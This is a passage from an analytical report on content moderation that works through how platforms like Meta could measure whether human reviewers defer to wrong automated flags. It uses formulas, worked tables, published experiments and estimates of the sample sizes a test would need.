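None of these measures counts reversals separately for posts that software flagged and a person then confirmed as violations. The wampum belt, the Argentine poem and the three abortion posts were all in this group. Each figure either combines such posts with other removals or leaves them out.

Meta's proactive rate is the share of violating posts that Meta found and acted on before anyone reported them. It combines posts that software removed by itself with posts that software sent to a reviewer. Meta's precision figure also covers both, along with removals that began with a user's report. The European accuracy indicators, by contrast, cover only automated removals, so they would include the breast cancer picture from Brazil but not the wampum belt, which a person decided to remove.

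Complaint figures do not show how often moderators uphold erroneous automated removals. The Commission's total does not separate complaints about decisions by software from complaints about decisions by reviewers, and neither do the dispute bodies' figures. Users can go to those bodies without first using the platform's own appeal, so some of the removals that Appeals Centre Europe overturned may never have had a human reviewer.

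The missing reversal rate is the share of decided appeals that succeeded when software had flagged the post and a person had confirmed the violation before its removal. A platform could publish this rate next to the one for fully automated removals, separately for each policy and language.

Meta's new measure of reviewer effectiveness, still unpublished, could eventually provide something similar. To be useful here, the results would have to separate machine-flagged posts from user-reported ones, and wrongful removals from missed violations.

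In 2023, after the abortion cases, the Oversight Board asked Meta for the figures it uses to evaluate its enforcement of the rules on violence and incitement, in enough detail to check the company's suggestion that the errors were not systemic. The Board did not specifically ask for figures on reversals of confirmed machine flags. But in those cases Meta could tell the Board that a classifier had flagged each post, how many people had reviewed it and what each had decided. The company therefore keeps at least some of the records needed to calculate the missing rate.

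## Estimating how much independent judgment reviewers apply

The reversal rate for machine flags that reviewers confirmed would show how often appeals undo reviewers' decisions. To estimate how much reviewers judge for themselves, a platform would also have to compare how they treat correct and incorrect flags. Let u be the chance that a reviewer upholds an incorrect flag, and c the chance that the reviewer upholds a correct one. The difference c − u is 100 percentage points for a perfect reviewer, who upholds every correct flag and no incorrect ones. It is zero for a reviewer who confirms every flag, because u and c are both 100 percent. It is also zero for a reviewer who decides by coin toss, so a small difference can mean bad judgment as well as deference.

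The share of flags that a reviewer confirms is much less informative. If 90 percent of flags are right, a perfect reviewer confirms only ten percentage points fewer than one who confirms every flag without reading the posts. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how an AI system and professional moderators handled ten uncivil comments on the news site AOL. They agreed on six, but chance alone would have produced agreement on about five, because the AI leaned towards publishing seven of the comments and the moderators published five. Ten comments are also too few to generalise from. Even a much higher rate of agreement would not have shown deference, because no moderators judged the same comments without the AI's initial decision.

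### What a precision figure implies about reviewers

Let g be the share of flags that are wrong. Reviewers then correctly remove a share (1 − g)c of all flagged posts and wrongly remove a share gu. Precision after review, P, is therefore:

P = (1 − g)c / [(1 − g)c + gu]

Solving for u gives:

u = (1 − g)c(1 − P) / (gP)

Suppose P is 0.91 and reviewers uphold 95 percent of right flags. For 1,000 flagged posts, the results depend heavily on g:

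| Share of flags that are wrong (g) | Right flags upheld | Wrong flags upheld | u | c − u | Share of all flags cleared |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 665 of 700 | 66 of 300 | 22% | 73 points | 27% |
| 15% | 808 of 850 | 80 of 150 | 53% | 42 points | 11% |
| 10% | 855 of 900 | 85 of 100 | 85% | 10 points | 6% |

Reviewers who catch most wrong flags and reviewers who catch very few can have the same precision. For example, if only 9 percent of flags were wrong, reviewers could reach 91 percent precision by confirming every flag.

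The value of 0.91 is only illustrative. Meta's precision of about 91 percent on Facebook combines removals by software alone with removals by people, and the precision of the two groups could differ widely. Suppose software made 60 percent of the removals and was right 96 percent of the time. People's removals would then have to be right only 83.5 percent of the time for the overall figure to be 91 percent. With 30 percent of flags wrong, u would be about 44 percent instead of 22 percent. If the software was less accurate than the people, u would be lower than in the table.

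Rounding the precision figure also affects the estimate of u. If 15 percent of flags are wrong, u is about 60 percent at 90 percent precision but 47 percent at 92 percent precision. The estimate is less sensitive to c. If reviewers upheld only 85 percent of right flags, u would fall from 53 to 48 percent.

The last column of the table suggests a way to narrow the range. Platforms know what share of flags their reviewers clear. If a platform published that share alongside the precision of human-confirmed removals, an outsider who assumed a value for c could work out both g and u. YouTube gave a rough version of this figure in 2020, when it said that reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

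A platform could avoid the assumption about c by having experts label a random sample of the flags reviewers upheld and another of the flags they cleared. The platform could then estimate how many wrong flags reviewers caught and how many violations they missed. In the first row of the table, for example, reviewers cleared 269 posts, of which 234 were harmless and 35 broke the rules. Meta's precision samples would not be enough, because they leave out everything reviewers cleared.

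### What a reversal rate leaves open

Reversal rates also do not show how often reviewers uphold wrongful removals. Suppose users appeal 1,000 removals and reviewers reverse 100. The published reversal rate would be 10 percent whether 100 of the removals were wrong and reviewers corrected them all, or 400 were wrong and reviewers upheld 75 percent of them.

The platform could tell these apart by checking a random sample of failed appeals. If reviewers had corrected every mistake, none of the 900 failed appeals would involve a harmless post. If they had corrected only a quarter, 300 would, and a sample of 100 should include about 33. That would be enough to tell, provided that whoever checked the sample did not repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

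Real figures are ambiguous in the same way. In the first quarter of 2023, Meta removed or put a warning screen over 12.4 million Facebook posts and 7.7 million Instagram posts under its rules on violence and incitement, according to the Oversight Board. It later restored about 315,000 of the Facebook posts (2.5 percent) and 96,000 of the Instagram posts (1.2 percent), most of them after an appeal. Facebook may have made twice as many mistakes per removal, it may have been better at correcting them, or its users may have appealed more often.

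### Why the Board's cases cannot supply a rate

The Board's cases are even less useful for estimating a rate, because a post normally reaches the Board only after a failed appeal. If two reviewers independently judged a million wrongly flagged posts and each made a mistake on 10 percent of them, the first would uphold 100,000 of the flags and the second would uphold 10,000 of those. Two people would have judged those 10,000 harmless posts to be violations, even though neither had deferred to anyone.

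If each reviewer instead upheld 80 percent of wrong flags, 640,000 posts would stay down after both reviews. The Board could fill its schedule for years from either group, and the cases it decided would look much the same. Its cases therefore show that two reviewers sometimes uphold the same wrong flag, but not how often.

The figure of 10,000 also depends on the reviewers making unrelated mistakes. If both reviewers misread the same 100,000 posts and judged the other 900,000 correctly, each would still have an error rate of 10 percent, but 100,000 posts would fail both reviews. That is ten times as many, even though neither reviewer deferred to the software or to the other. Even a complete count of posts that failed twice would therefore not show how many reviewers had relied on the software or on a colleague.

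### Separating deference from shared error

Reviewers can make the same mistake as the software because they apply the same bad rule, see the same fragment of a post or work with a faulty tool. In Somaliland, reviewers rejected four appeals over ordinary news posts that no machine had flagged. To isolate the effect of a flag, a platform would need to know what its reviewers would have decided about the same posts without one.

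Let e be the error rate on the same harmless posts shown without a flag, and d the share of decisions that reviewers make by deference. On a wrongly flagged post, a reviewer who defers always upholds the flag. A reviewer who does not defer upholds it only by misreading the post, which happens with probability e. So:

u = d + (1 − d)e

If reviewers uphold 50 percent of wrong flags but would wrongly remove only 20 percent of the same posts without a flag, d is 37.5 percent. Out of 1,000 wrong flags, they uphold 375 by deference. They judge the other 625 for themselves and misread 125, for a total of 500 upheld. Eliminating deference would save 300 of the 375 posts, because reviewers would still misread the other 75.

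If e were also 50 percent, d would be zero. The reviewers would be just as bad at catching wrong flags, but hiding the flag would change nothing. To do better, they would need clearer rules, the rest of the post or more time. The Argentine poem, which reviewers saw only in part, is probably an example of this.

Deference also affects right flags. Let h be the chance that a reviewer recognises a violating post without a flag. Then c = d + (1 − d)h, and subtracting the equation for u gives:

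c − u = (1 − d)(h − e)

A low c − u is hard to interpret. A score of 30 points could come from reviewers who never defer but have trouble telling harmful posts from harmless ones (h = 70 percent, e = 40 percent). It could also come from excellent reviewers (h = 90 percent, e = 10 percent) who defer on five posts out of eight.

Deference has some benefit, because most flags may be right. In the example with d at 37.5 percent and e at 20, suppose h is 92 percent. Deference raises c from 92 to 95 percent and u from 20 to 50 percent. If 150 of 1,000 flags are wrong, deference leads reviewers to remove about 26 more violating posts and 45 more harmless ones. If only 50 are wrong, they remove about 29 more violating posts and 15 more harmless ones. A platform whose flags are nearly always right might accept this tradeoff, particularly for dangerous content. But it should check the figures separately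 for categories such as counter-speech, where far more flags may be wrong.

The formula for d assumes that reviewers are equally likely to defer on every post. They probably defer more when they are unsure, often on posts they would have misread anyway, so the true share of deference is probably higher than the formula gives. With u at 50 percent and e at 20 percent, the true share must be at least 30 percent, because the flag changed that many decisions, and at most 50 percent, because reviewers upheld no more than that.

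A flag can also make reviewers check posts more carefully. If it highlights a phrase and reviewers then notice the quotation marks around it, u could be lower than e, and the formula would give a negative d. Reviewers might still be deferring to the flag in that case, but the extra care would have outweighed any deference.

### Tests a platform could run

The most direct test would send the same posts to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and show the flag to only one group. Reviewers who know that their queue contains only suspicious posts will treat the queue as a flag, so the platform would also have to mix in plenty of ordinary posts and tell the group without flags that it had chosen posts at random. Both groups would need to see the same amount of each post and work under the same rules and time pressure. Otherwise e would include the effect of better working conditions as well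 as the effect of removing the flag.

A variation would change only whether reviewers are told that a person or an automated system flagged the post. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which teachers in Greece saw student work with a deliberately wrong grade. Some were told that another teacher had given the grade, others that an AI system had. Both groups corrected lenient grades at similar rates, but teachers were much less likely to correct a harsh grade when they thought it came from AI. The gap between the final grade and the deserved one was 22 percent wider in the AI group.

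A wrong flag resembles a harsh grade, because both mark a fault that isn't there. Teachers have different training and incentives from moderators, so the result may not carry over. But a platform could copy the design by telling some reviewers that software had flagged a post and others that a user had reported it. If both groups made the same number of mistakes, reviewers might be trusting any earlier accusation, or they might simply be misreading the posts. A third group, told of neither a flag nor a report, would separate these explanations.

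Another way to measure u is to plant innocent posts in the queue with false flags. Experts would have to agree beforehand that each post broke no rule, and the posts would need to resemble those that automated systems remove by mistake. If the platform planted only holiday photographs, reviewers would spot them at once and score very well. A useful set would include news reports, reclaimed slurs and posts quoting people the author opposes.

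Platforms should also check how reviewers respond when the software is right, since a reviewer who rejects every flag would score perfectly on planted innocent posts. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 450 members of the public reported illegal content. One group had no AI help, and everyone else got correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another. This design shows how the same person responds to good and bad advice. The wrong advice was about posts that were illegal, so a platform would have to adapt the design to study wrongful removals.

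The layout of the review tool could affect the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If clearing a post takes more clicks than removing it, reviewers may uphold wrong flags to save time. Meta's reviewers have to choose a violation when they remove a post, which could make them more likely to clear it. A platform could test for these effects by making both decisions equally easy for some of its reviewers.

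### Checking decisions a second time

A platform unwilling to experiment on live posts could run a blind second review. It would take a random sample of flags that reviewers had upheld or cleared and give the posts to new people, without the flag or the earlier decision. Ordinary reviewers with the same tool and rules would show what colleagues decide without a flag, which gives an estimate of e. Experts who see the full post and are free to consider context would show which of the original decisions were wrong. The platform needs both groups, because ordinary reviewers might repeat a shared error, and experts might catch the error without revealing whether deference to the flag had caused it.

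Choosing the sample at random would cost more than checking only suspicious decisions. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) propose a cheaper system, developed at Google. A language model judges the same posts as human reviewers, and if it confidently disagrees with a reviewer, more people review the post and the majority decides. This could find many mistakes, but not those the model and the reviewer both make. A small random sample would show how many of those there are.

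The experts can also be wrong. In a test by Thomas and colleagues, the model's labels differed from Google's human labels in 5,896 of 80,000 decisions. The researchers reviewed 400 of these disagreements. On hate speech, they sided with the model 49 percent of the time and with the human label 43 percent of the time, and could not decide the rest without more context. On violent extremism, they sided with the human label 50 percent of the time and with the model 34 percent. The researchers were not trained in Google's policies, so they may have been mistaken. A platform testing its reviewers should therefore have several experts judge each post separately and report how often they disagree. A post that splits the experts evenly is a poor test of whether reviewers defer to the automated decision.

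### What moderators did when they saw machine labels

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment close to the one that would measure d. They recruited 25 professional Snapchat moderators, who each judged 2,400 English text posts. The moderators saw a third of the posts alone, a third with the rule that each post supposedly broke, and a third with the supposedly hateful words highlighted and labelled. The researchers wrote the labels to imitate a model that makes some mistakes.

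In each third, 10 percent of the posts broke no rule, but any explanation the moderators saw for them was false. Some of these posts were counter-speech, such as one that asked whether women were scum and answered "Shut up". Its false explanation left out the label marking the author's disagreement. Another 10 percent were hateful posts with a wrong explanation, and the rest were hateful posts with a correct one.

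The explanations did not significantly change the moderators' accuracy, even on the innocent posts alone. In the formula, u was close to e and d was close to zero. A large effect would probably have shown up, but a small one might not have. If moderators misjudged 20 percent of innocent posts without a label and 25 percent with one, d would be about 6 percent.

This experiment is the best evidence here that professional moderators can resist a wrong label, but it differs from ordinary work in ways that could matter. The researchers told moderators to judge the post and not the explanation, which may have put them on their guard. In a survey afterwards, 80 percent said they looked at the general rule only when in doubt, and another 12 percent said they ignored it. Moderators relied more on the highlighted words. Sixty percent used them consistently, and the highlighting made decisions 1.34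 seconds faster on average.

The posts that moderators saw alone were also mostly hateful, because the researchers wanted to imitate a normal queue, so moderators could have come to expect a violation in all three conditions. The experiment tested whether an explanation adds to deference, but it could have missed deference to a post simply being in the queue.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia where software scores each edit for how likely it is to be damaging. Volunteers who turn on a particular feature see a coloured flag on edits that score above certain thresholds. Edits just above and just below a threshold should be almost equally good, so a sudden jump in how often volunteers undo them is probably due to the flag.

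The chance that someone would undo an edit rose from about 6 to 17 percent at the threshold for "maybe damaging" and from about 25 to 47 percent at the threshold for "likely damaging".

Deference could explain this, but so could the flag drawing attention to the edit. Nobody has to review every edit on Wikipedia, and volunteers are more likely to look at flagged ones. Suppose they look at 10 percent of unflagged edits and 30 percent of flagged ones, and undo 57 percent of the edits they look at. The flag would then raise the share of edits undone from 5.7 to 17.1 percent without changing anyone's judgment.

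TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested whether flags led to unfair decisions by counting how often a third person restored an edit that someone had undone. If volunteers had been trusting wrong flags, such restorations should have become more common above the thresholds, but they did not. For editors without an account, the share restored fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from about 3.1 to 2.8 percent. This supports the attention explanation, although the third person may have seen the same flag and deferred to it, and many unfair decisions may have gone unnoticed.

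Attention matters less for a reviewer at Meta, who has to decide on every post in the queue, but the method could still be useful there. If a platform shows reviewers a warning only above a certain score, it can compare their decisions on posts just above and below that score without running a new experiment. It would have to make sure that reviewers judged posts on both sides of the score.

### How many posts a test would need

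When the Oversight Board asked for Meta's accuracy data after the abortion cases, the Board suggested, as an example, a sample of 500 Facebook posts and 500 Instagram posts, all in English and from American users. How much such a sample could show about deference depends on which posts Meta chose. A sample of removed posts could show precision but not u, because it would leave out the wrong flags that reviewers had caught. A sample of all flagged posts would include them, so it could show both.

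Even then, 500 posts would give only a rough answer. If 15 percent of the flags were wrong, the sample would contain 75 wrong flags, and an estimate of u near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 points. To reduce the margin to 5 points, Meta would need about 385 wrong flags, or roughly 2,600 flagged posts. It would need the same number again for each language or type of post it wanted to report separately.

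Comparing reviewers with and without flags would double the number of reviews. The Snapchat moderators took about 18 seconds per post, and at that speed 5,200 reviews would take 26 hours. Experts would need much longer to agree on the right answers, but would have to do so only once for each post.
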